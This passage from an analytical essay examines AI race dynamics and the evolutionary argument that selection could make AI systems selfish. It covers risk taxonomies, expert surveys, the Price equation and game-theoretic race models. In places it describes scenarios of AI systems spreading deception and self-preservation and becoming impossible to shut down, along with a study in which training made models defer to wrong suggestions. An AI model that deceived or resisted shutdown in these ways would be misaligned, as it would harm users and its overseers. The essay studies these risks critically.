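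The race also includes automation, in which a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that replaces them, as hand-loom weavers lost to factories. AI research could also be automated. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class research, running at 100 times human speed, and suggest that they might achieve decades of progress in a few months; regulators would have the same few months to keep up.

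Finally, people could come to depend on AI so heavily that they forget how to manage without it. This could happen without any attack or accident, as people hand over one task after another for convenience and have less and less reason to learn anything difficult. The survey calls this "enfeeblement" and compares it to the film *WALL-E*.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or some other disaster from which humanity could never recover. At the end of this discussion, Hendrycks and colleagues give their opinion that the most likely route to one is a failure to work together to end AI races. They attach no probability to this and don't explain how they weighed the race against the other three sources of risk. They state this opinion after an argument about incentives that make everyone worse off and before they introduce evolution, so a reader who rejected the theory of selfish AI could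 still agree with them.

### Evolution in the race chapter

The evolutionary part of the chapter mostly condenses Hendrycks's earlier paper, including his point that developers who select for safety may lose to others who don't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people have only nominal influence over which AIs spread, and they cite OpenAI and Anthropic becoming more commercial as examples of good intentions that didn't last. In their account, companies later put AIs in charge of developing other AIs, and people lose even that influence.

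To show who would win, they ask the reader to imagine a new human species. Its members never die of old age, become 30 percent faster at thinking and acting every year, and can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars each. Such a species would surely gain more influence than ours. But its members decide when to have offspring and presumably have the money to pay for them. The outcome would be much less obvious if ordinary humans paid for each birth and chose the parents. An AI company deciding which model to run is closer to that position.

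The second story, "Autonomous Economy", begins with people letting AIs draft their emails. Soon companies hand over whole departments to AIs because their competitors have. The companies make more copies of whichever models perform best, and unknowingly spread deception and self-preservation wherever those traits help. Business becomes too fast for people to follow, so they give up more control. They lose their skills and grow attached to AI companions, and some argue that AIs should have rights. When the AIs begin to cause harm, nobody can turn them off.

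In this story, natural selection explains how companies that want performance unknowingly get deception too. Much of the rest would happen even if every AI were honest, because an honest system can also be too fast to supervise and too useful to give up. Selection matters mainly at the end, when people's dependence on AIs becomes a catastrophe because those AIs have become selfish. The claim that deception makes a model more successful is simply an assumption in the story.

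### What they propose

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to hold all developers to common safety standards, so that a careful company doesn't lose to a careless one. The rules, they say, should reward companies for being safer rather than for having more money or better lawyers. They suggest that countries make treaties or less formal agreements, preferably with a way to check compliance. They also want people to keep control of important decisions, above all the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Finally, they want companies to document their training data.

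"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" suggests that public control of general-purpose AI may eventually be necessary, which is its most ambitious idea. Countries could develop advanced AI together in a single project, as European countries study particle physics together at CERN. Without rivals, the project would face much less pressure to cut corners. But it would also concentrate power, and the paper's chapter on malicious use warns about governments and corporations that use AI to entrench themselves. A measure against the AI race could therefore increase the risk from malicious use, another of the paper's four sources of risk.

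### A source of harm or a condition for it

An AI race causes harm only indirectly, by leading someone to build or deploy something that then goes wrong. This distinguishes it from events such as a terrorist releasing a virus or a laboratory leaking a model.

In the survey's chapter on connections between risks, the race makes other failures more likely or worse, and those failures do the damage. In one example, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, a thief steals one of its AI systems, and someone uses the system for an attack. In another, researchers under pressure at a careless organization mistake improvements in general ability for improvements in safety. They produce a powerful system sooner, have less time to learn how to control it, and lose control of it. Military competition can also make a loss of control deadlier, because the AI may be running weapons.

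Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reach a similar view. They list competitive deployment beside misalignment, misuse and organizational failure, but argue that competition often works through other mechanisms rather than as a separate initiating event. They add that competition does not always reduce safety, since companies can, for instance, compete to be the most reliable.

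Hendrycks and colleagues stress in their chapter on organizations that accidents can also happen without a race. The space race had largely ended when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986. Chernobyl was a state project with no foreign competitor. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. This last example is less convincing because the Soviet Union was developing anthrax as a weapon during the Cold War. Military competition therefore helps explain why the anthrax was there, even if it doesn't explain the poor maintenance.

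The race still deserves its own category for two reasons. First, the race requires different measures. Arresting a terrorist or improving one company's safety culture leaves the next company under the same pressure to hurry. Reducing that pressure takes measures such as common rules. Second, enfeeblement doesn't fit any other category. If people gradually hand over everything to AIs that work well, competition has played a part, but there has been no malicious use, accident or rogue AI.

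The survey's AI race category covers both a pressure that raises other risks and a gradual loss of human influence that could happen even if none of those risks came about. A flash war falls somewhere between the two, because it needs both an accident to begin it and a rival to retaliate against.

Because these categories overlap, their risks are hard to add up. If a developer rushes and a thief steals its model as a result, the theft belongs under the AI race, organizational failure and malicious use. Anyone who estimated the risk from each of the four sources separately and added the estimates could count that theft three times. Hendrycks and colleagues give no estimates, so they avoid this problem.

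### Where other classifications put competition

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists at Berkeley, released their classification, *TASRA* (2023), in the same month as the survey. It sorts risks mainly by whether anyone intends harm, according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Critch and Russell discuss competition largely under "diffusion of responsibility", where many people contribute to a harmful outcome and nobody is accountable. In one of their scenarios, companies automate their management to keep up with one another, and eventually trade mostly among themselves while using up resources that people need to live. The scenario resembles "Autonomous Economy", but it doesn't depend on natural selection making the AIs selfish.

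Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These correspond fairly closely to Hendrycks and colleagues' categories of malicious use, rogue AIs, organizational accidents and the AI race. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the AI race is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, DeepMind's plan does not address that cause. But the paper is limited to technical measures, and training methods can't make a competitor slow down.

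The nearest thing to an official classification comes from a series of reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the latest edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recognize only three kinds of risk:

- **Malicious use**, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
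- **Malfunctions**, including unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks**, which come from the wide use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

The list does not include the race, which Bengio and colleagues discuss in their chapter on managing risk as one of several "market failures". They argue that developers have too little reason to prevent harm from AI because much of it falls on people who neither make nor buy it. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious one. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are being less cautious. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run.

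Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also treats the race as making other dangers worse. In his speech at the UN Security Council in September 2026, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful, "further amplifying these risks".

### Losing influence without selfish AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without the AIs doing anything unusual. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and have to keep them fairly content. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output.

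If AI does most of the work, this connection weakens. Less money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition drives each step, since managers and officials who keep people involved tend to be outcompeted by those who don't. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and swaying public opinion.

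All of this could happen without AIs seeking power together or even being selfish. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. An AI that does a clerk's job as intended still removes one economic reason to provide for clerks. Even this AI is "selfish" in Hendrycks's broad sense, but calling it that does not help explain the outcome.

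*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with small disruptions building up until a critical event. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the gradual scenarios share the assumption that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. A critic could dispute this assumption. If AI stopped improving while employers still needed people for half their work, workers and voters would keep much of their influence.

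Kulveit and colleagues apply evolution to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread even though they harm the people who hold them. Until now this harm has been limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs can create ideas and pass them on, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it ruins.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Someone looking only at the companies' incentives would not have expected this trait to spread between rivals, since none of them wanted it.

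But Sydney is a modest example. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm has been small and that companies now usually adjust their models to keep Sydney from appearing, so deliberate selection by people seems to work here. The example may not show that Sydney has much of an advantage over other characters, since a model that has learned from enough text about Hamlet can imitate Hamlet too.

### Counting risks and asking experts

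The largest classification is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues introduced in *The AI risk repository* (2024). They collect risks from other people's classifications and sort them by cause and by the area of life they affect. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a review that calls competitive dynamics an "emerging" area, reports that an early version had 777 risks from 43 sources. The repository now has 1,725 risks from 74 sources, in 24 categories.

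"Competitive dynamics" is one of the repository's 24 categories, under social, economic and environmental risks. Its definition covers developers and states that build and deploy AI quickly for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Although the race has its own category, the definition describes it as something that raises another risk, and does not mention copying or inheritance. Selection pressures appear in a different category, on interactions among many AI systems. The repository therefore separates the race from evolution, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them together.

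A risk enters the repository because somebody wrote it down, so more entries may mean only that more people are writing about AI. They don't show that a risk is real or growing. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls the repository a map and notes that it doesn't show how to measure any of the risks on it.

The classifications are also not independent of one another. The repository includes TASRA among its sources. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, belonged to the writing group for the 2026 safety report, and Hendrycks was one of the report's informal reviewers. These works all mention competition partly because their writers read and respond to each other.

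Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate the repository's categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. After three rounds in late 2025, competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

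The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies took no new measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction. With practical, affordable measures, the estimate fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk. The drop may be large because the experts think races are relatively easy to restrain, or only because the initial estimate was high. Saeri and colleagues say their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

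They also say that the numbers summarize the experts' beliefs and are not measured frequencies. Some experts had volunteered through a public form, and all of them gave these estimates only for risks in their own fields, where they may be especially worried. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

Double counting is also a problem here. Several experts named race pressures as a reason to expect the other severe risks. One who feared that a company would rush out an AI capable of serious cyberattacks could have reported that fear under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks, or under all three. It is also hard to tell from the ratings how the experts thought a race would do harm. An expert who expected natural selection to produce selfish AIs could have given the same rating as one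 who worried only about careless companies.

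## What mathematical models of selection and racing show

Researchers have studied AI using biologists' equation for how selection changes a population and economists' models of contests in which each competitor decides how much care to take. The equation can track the traits of AI systems but leaves out competitors' planning. The contest models include that planning, but the AI in them is usually just a prize that may turn out to be a disaster.

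### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change. It splits the change in a population's average trait, from one period to the next, into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

For a population of AI agents, the symbols have these meanings:

- *z* is how much of the trait an agent has.
- *w* is the agent's fitness, here the number of copies of it in use one period later.
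- *w̄* is the average fitness of all the agents.
- Δ*z* is the average trait of an agent's copies minus the trait of the agent itself.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average of *w*Δ*z* over all the agents, so agents that leave many copies count for more.

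The covariance part is the effect of selection. The other part is called transmission and covers any change that happens during copying.

Suppose that half of 1,000 agents are loosely constrained, like the agent whose owner tells it only to avoid getting caught, and half are strictly constrained. Loose agents have a *z* of 1 and strict agents a *z* of 0, so the average of *z* is the share of loose agents. If each loose agent leaves 1.2 copies per period and each strict agent leaves 1.0, one period later there are 600 loose and 500 strict agents, and the loose share has risen from 50 to 54.5 percent. The equation gives the same answer, since the covariance (0.05) divided by the average fitness (1.1) is about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. Copying doesn't change an agent's *z*, so the transmission term is zero.

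If regulators catch and withdraw 30 percent of the loose agents, 420 remain beside the 500 strict ones, and the loose share falls to 45.7 percent. The break-even point is one in six, because withdrawing 100 of the 600 loose agents leaves 500 in each group.

If regulators instead do nothing and developers retrain 10 percent of the new loose copies to be strict, 540 of the 1,100 agents are loose, or 49.1 percent. Customers still favor loose agents as strongly as before, so selection alone would still raise the loose share by about 4.5 points, but retraining lowers it by about 5.5.

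The three cases differ more over time. If nobody intervenes and the copying rates stay the same, the loose share reaches 86 percent after ten periods. If regulators keep withdrawing 30 percent, it drops to 15 percent and continues to fall. If developers keep retraining 10 percent, it settles at 40 percent, where retraining removes loose agents as fast as selection adds them. Biologists know many such balances, and Frank (2011) derives several from the Price equation in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*. To eliminate loose agents, developers would have to retrain more than one in six of the new copies every period.

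### Which way selection pushes

Price's equation holds whether loose agents spread or die out. To conclude that selection will fill the world with selfish AIs, one has to show that selfish traits get an agent copied more and that nothing during copying cancels the effect. *Price's equation made clear* stresses that the mathematics gives no reason to expect selection to outweigh changes during copying, or the reverse.

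Hendrycks's appendix assumes that copying is unbiased, requiring that variation be retained "without developmental bias". His source for the conditions, Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), gives an example from Robert Brandon of what can happen when copying is biased. In a population of twelve, richer individuals have more children, and rich parents tend to have rich children, but children also tend to be slightly poorer than their parents. This downward bias exactly cancels the effect of the rich having more children, so the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last, even though the population has variation, inheritance and differences in fitness.

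AI developers bias the copying process on purpose. A company that finds its sales agent lying to customers will probably try to train the lying out of the next version. So Hendrycks's condition may well fail for the traits that worry him most. His conclusion could still hold, because his conditions are sufficient for evolution by natural selection but may not be necessary. And if the people who rate a model's answers reward confident falsehoods, the bias could make each version more deceptive than the last, even if deceptive versions sell no better than honest ones.

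Hendrycks's conditions also assume that generations do not overlap, which is true of annual plants but not of people or AI models. Godfrey-Smith points out that when two types have the same number of offspring, the one that breeds sooner can still take over. Similarly, a company that replaces its agents every week could spread a trait much faster than one that replaces them every year, even if each replacement has the same effect.

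The Price equation also cannot identify causes. Okasha and Otsuka explain in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that it is a statistical identity, and that reading its terms as causes requires further assumptions about what affects what. For example, the quirks of Internet Explorer would have had a positive covariance with fitness while the browser was spreading, even if they did nothing to help it spread.

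*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* adds that the equation makes no prediction about the next generation, because fitness may depend on different things by then. The ten-period figures above come from assuming that nothing changes. The first big scandal involving a loose agent might change how many customers want one.

The Price equation applies to so many processes that its success in describing AI is not evidence that AI evolves in Darwin's sense. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), for example, uses it to describe common learning algorithms, including the standard methods for training neural networks.

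### A trait that nobody rewarded

The equation is more useful when there is something to measure. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The "population" is the answers a single model might give. Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" to describe how a feature that doesn't affect the score becomes more common when high-scoring answers tend to have it.

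A small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a note in the prompt that another person had suggested a particular option. The model was rewarded only for correct answers. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 rounds of training, the researchers tested whether wrong suggestions could sway the model.

When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, some models ended up following almost every wrong one. This happened in one of three runs at 50 percent, and in two of three at both 75 and 90 percent. When the suggestions were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or when there were none, the effect stayed close to zero. The Price equation accounted for the average change across runs to within 1.6 percentage points. In a second experiment, on features inside a larger model, the equation's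 estimates of the change at each step correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

Nobody rewarded deference here, but it still helped models answer correctly. With four options, following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, while following one that is right a quarter of the time does not. An economist could therefore have foreseen the danger by asking what the model stood to gain from deferring. Predicting which runs would go wrong would have been harder, since models in the same conditions turned out differently. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

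The experiment involved training one model, not a market, but the same arithmetic would apply when companies copy the most profitable sales agent and unknowingly copy its fraud.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work on AI races builds on a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

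A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it has also made a disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

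*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know only their own capability and in which they know everyone's. If *μ* is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
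|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five changes the risk greatly, as does halving the enmity. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. At full enmity, for example, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Although adding teams usually increases the risk, it can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with more teams, a weak one is less likely to win.

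All of these results assume that the teams understand the contest and calculate correctly. Each team chooses once, no team copies another, and the winning AI's only trait is whether it works or fails.

### Races in which developers imitate each other

In evolutionary game theory, players imitate successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models 100 virtual developers who race in pairs, and those that do badly tend to copy the strategy of those that do well. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others begin safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

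Precautions cost money and take time. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one, where *s* now stands for speed, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. In a short race for a very large prize, almost all of a developer's payoff comes from the prize. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the prize is worth 1 per round to a safe developer that wins it alone.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
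|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 1.5 × (1 − *p*) | 0.75 × (1 − *p*) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the setback risk *p* is above 33 percent, because 0.75 × (1 − *p*) is then less than 0.5. The general threshold is 1 − 1/*s*. But safe conduct spreads by imitation only if it does better on average against an even mixture of rivals, which requires a risk above 78 percent, or 1 − 1/(3*s*) in general. At a risk of 60 percent, everyone would get 0.5 if all were safe and 0.3 if all were unsafe, but against an even mixture safe developers average 0.25 and unsafe ones 0.45, so unsafe conduct spreads.

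Han and colleagues therefore think that regulation of short races helps only in the middle range, between 33 and 78 percent in this example. Developers adopt precautions anyway above that range, while below it everyone gains from speed and rules against speed do harm. Developers that match their rival's conduct make little difference in a short race, because an unsafe rival's head start is worth so much. In long races, the regular income from each round matters more than the final prize, and safe developers often win. Han and colleagues find that encouraging some risk can then be worthwhile.

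Later papers use the same game to compare remedies. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing all unsafe conduct reduces it in the middle range of risk but also suppresses useful innovation when the risk is lower. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) considers rewards as well as penalties, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers voluntarily commit to safe conduct. To use these results, a regulator would need to know the risk fairly well. AI experts disagree about whether it is near zero or near one, so they could not say which range applies.

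The same table can be analyzed without evolution by assuming that each developer calculates its best response to its rival. A developer facing an unsafe rival will always be unsafe too, since being safe earns it nothing. A developer facing a safe rival will be safe if the setback risk is above 67 percent. Above that level there are two stable outcomes, all safe and all unsafe, and calculation alone does not determine which will occur. Imitation favors the unsafe outcome when the risk is between 67 and 78 percent and the safe one when it is higher. Evolution therefore adds to the analysis mostly by selecting between outcomes that ordinary game theory already allows.

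In these models, the conduct of developers evolves while the AI systems stay the same. The models therefore provide no evidence for or against the claim that AIs become selfish.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models let competitors change course during the race, or try to quantify it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three labs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. It has two reasons to go faster than the labs would choose together: it may win the market, and a catastrophe would also ruin the other labs, so it bears only part of the risk its speed creates.

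In Gan's main example, three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that suited all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. Gan then removes the two reasons for haste one at a time. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest for the market explains about 65 percent of the difference in risk. Its share falls to 44 percent when Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

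These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed behavior. The comparisons between policies are probably more useful than the dates. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partway. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

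Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the risk is low, while at high risk the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and waiting are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

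Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 30 percent a year, and that safety can advance only half as fast as capability. If both firms limit capability to the pace of safety, their profits still grow by 15 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both do better by holding to that pace if racing carries a risk of disaster above 15 percent a year. This is true even if the firms care only about profit, because a disaster would end their profits.

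Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose once and can use information only to decide how big a risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when a rival abandons restraint.

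Most of these models leave out a great deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has only two identical competitors, who cannot affect how fast safety research advances. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on races with a single winner and ignoring users, whose expectations also influence what companies build. Several AI products can succeed at the same time, in which case coming second is much less disastrous than the models assume.

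### Ten percent against 99 percent

Game theorists disagree about which dilemma an AI race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Others call it a trust dilemma, in which a country prefers to hold back if its rival does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) looks for the conditions under which self-interested states would pause. Which dilemma applies depends on how bad each outcome is, as the military example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* shows.

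Hendrycks and colleagues compare a 10 percent risk of extinction from automated weapons with a 99 percent chance of losing a war without them. In the simplest comparison, which multiplies each probability by how bad the outcome is, a leader would automate if extinction were less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

But a leader who refrains isn't safe from the enemy's machines, and one who automates may still lose. Let defeat cost *D* and extinction cost *E*. Suppose each side that automates adds its own independent 10 percent risk of extinction, that a side automating alone wins 99 percent of the time, and that the odds are even if both sides make the same choice. The expected cost to one side is then:

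| | Rival automates | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | 0.19*E* + 0.405*D* | 0.1*E* + 0.009*D* |
| Refrain | 0.1*E* + 0.891*D* | 0.5*D* |

The 0.19 is the chance that at least one of two automated militaries causes extinction (1 − 0.9²). There is a 0.81 chance that neither does, in which case each side is equally likely to be defeated, so each side's overall chance of defeat is 0.405.

Automating against a rival that also automates raises the expected loss from extinction by 0.09*E* and lowers the expected loss from defeat by 0.486*D*, so it is worthwhile only if *E* is less than 5.4*D*. If the rival refrains, the threshold is about 4.9*D*. Both sides would prefer that neither automate as long as extinction is more than half as bad as defeat. The situation is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *E* is between 0.5*D* and about 4.9*D*, and a trust dilemma only when *E* is between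 about 4.9*D* and 5.4*D*. Above 5.4*D*, each side should refrain whatever the other does.

A leader who thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction is therefore in the trap that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A leader who thinks extinction would be ten times worse should refrain from automating, even if defeat is then almost certain. The result also depends on the estimated risk. If each side's automation carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, automating against an automating rival is the better choice as long as the loss from extinction is below 10.3*D*. At 20 percent, the limit falls to about 3*D*. Generals who underestimate the danger may thus automate when, by their own values, they should not.

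### Where the two accounts predict different things

Competitive incentives and natural selection often lead to the same prediction, that developers under pressure will take less care. The two explanations differ on a few points that researchers could in principle check.

Race models and selection models differ on whether the AIs themselves change. In the race models, competition makes developers hurry or skip precautions, and any harm comes from that. If selection is also at work, traits that help an AI get copied will become more common, including traits nobody asked for. One could test for this by measuring, for example, how often the agents on the market deceive customers and whether the more deceptive ones gain users. One would also have to compare each agent with its successor, because deception could increase through the way all companies train their models, which would be transmission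 rather than selection in the terms of the Price equation.

The accounts also differ on whether anyone has to intend to race. The teams in Armstrong's model cut precautions because they know they have rivals, and would stop if they believed they were alone. But a company with no interest in beating anyone might still pick up risky features by copying a successful product. So if selection matters, risky traits should also spread among companies that feel little pressure. If those traits appear only where companies fear a rival, incentives are enough to explain the pattern. Deliberate racing would not rule out selection, though, since both can happen at once.

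The third difference is what happens after people agree to stop racing. In Gan's model, a binding common rule removes the problem because the labs no longer gain by hurrying. Selection, however, continues as long as some agents are copied more than others. In the example with 1,000 agents, if all developers agreed to release no new models but customers kept choosing among the existing ones, the loose share would still rise from 50 to 86 percent in ten periods. An agreement that also covered which agents people may copy could prevent this, as the withdrawals did, so the two accounts differ here only on narrow agreements. The difference would be much larger if AIs ever controlled their own copying, because an agreement among people would not bind them.

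## Whether AI development resembles breeding or wild evolution

So far people control the copying of AI systems, and some of Hendrycks's critics think this undermines his prediction. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they have escaped and choose their own mates again. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated by this test, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. They conclude that the character of wild animals is a poor guide to what AI will become.

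They made this argument in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. In 2026 three scientists objected to it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Boudry published a commentary there, and the three scientists replied. Both sides accept that selection acts on AI systems, but they disagree about how closely it resembles the selection that shaped wild animals.

### Darwinian spaces

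Boudry and Friederich take their framework from *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), in which Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He imagines a space in which each dimension is one way a population can be more or less Darwinian. The dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design lead to small changes in fitness, and whether individuals succeed through their own characteristics or through luck.

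Populations can be marginal cases for different reasons. Slime molds have no clear divide between generations. Empires grow and shrink but don't clearly have offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without ever mutating. Boudry and Friederich think AI development departs from the standard case in four main ways:

| | Standard Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Chance mutations | Mostly changes that engineers make for a reason |
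| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| Transmission | From parents to offspring | Also between rival companies |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | People choose, with some foresight |

Hendrycks does not specify where most of the variation among AI systems will come from. When a cell copies its DNA, it first gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and after repairs at most about one in ten billion remains wrong per generation. A computer can copy a file without errors, so useful variation has to come mainly from people or AIs that change a system on purpose.

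Large redesigns could interrupt the gradual process Hendrycks describes. Suppose a tendency to resist shutdown grew slightly over ten versions of a model. Training the eleventh from scratch might remove it, but it might come back if the developer reused the data and tests that had encouraged it.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when companies share innovations so freely that lines of descent become tangled. That seems too strong. They acknowledge that bacteria often pass genes to one another, and antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. Horizontal transmission can help a harmful trait reach new lineages, as when Sydney's personality reached models from Microsoft's competitors.

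Foresight matters most to the argument. Aircraft designers use aerodynamics as well as trial and error, and AI engineers likewise have some idea, though far from a perfect one, of what a change will do. Even when the changes are random, people can choose which results to keep, and so can determine the direction of selection. The other three differences affect how fast selection works and how easily anyone can trace it.

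### One term for two kinds of selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI because AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which apply whether people or nature does the selecting. To argue that it will make AI selfish, he draws on evolution in the living world, where selection has mostly been blind, meaning that nobody chose which animals would breed. Boudry and Friederich object that the meaning of "natural selection" changes between the two steps. They consider whether breeding counts as natural selection a purely verbal question, but think an argument has to use the term consistently.

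Dogs are their counterexample to the claim that selection produces selfishness. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. The dogs varied, their puppies resembled them, and some left more puppies than others, so Lewontin's conditions held in full, yet the result was close to the opposite of selfishness. Other breeders selected for aggression and produced the American Bully XL, which can endanger even its owner. Domestication therefore doesn't guarantee safety, since an army that kept whichever AI was best at killing would also be domesticating it.

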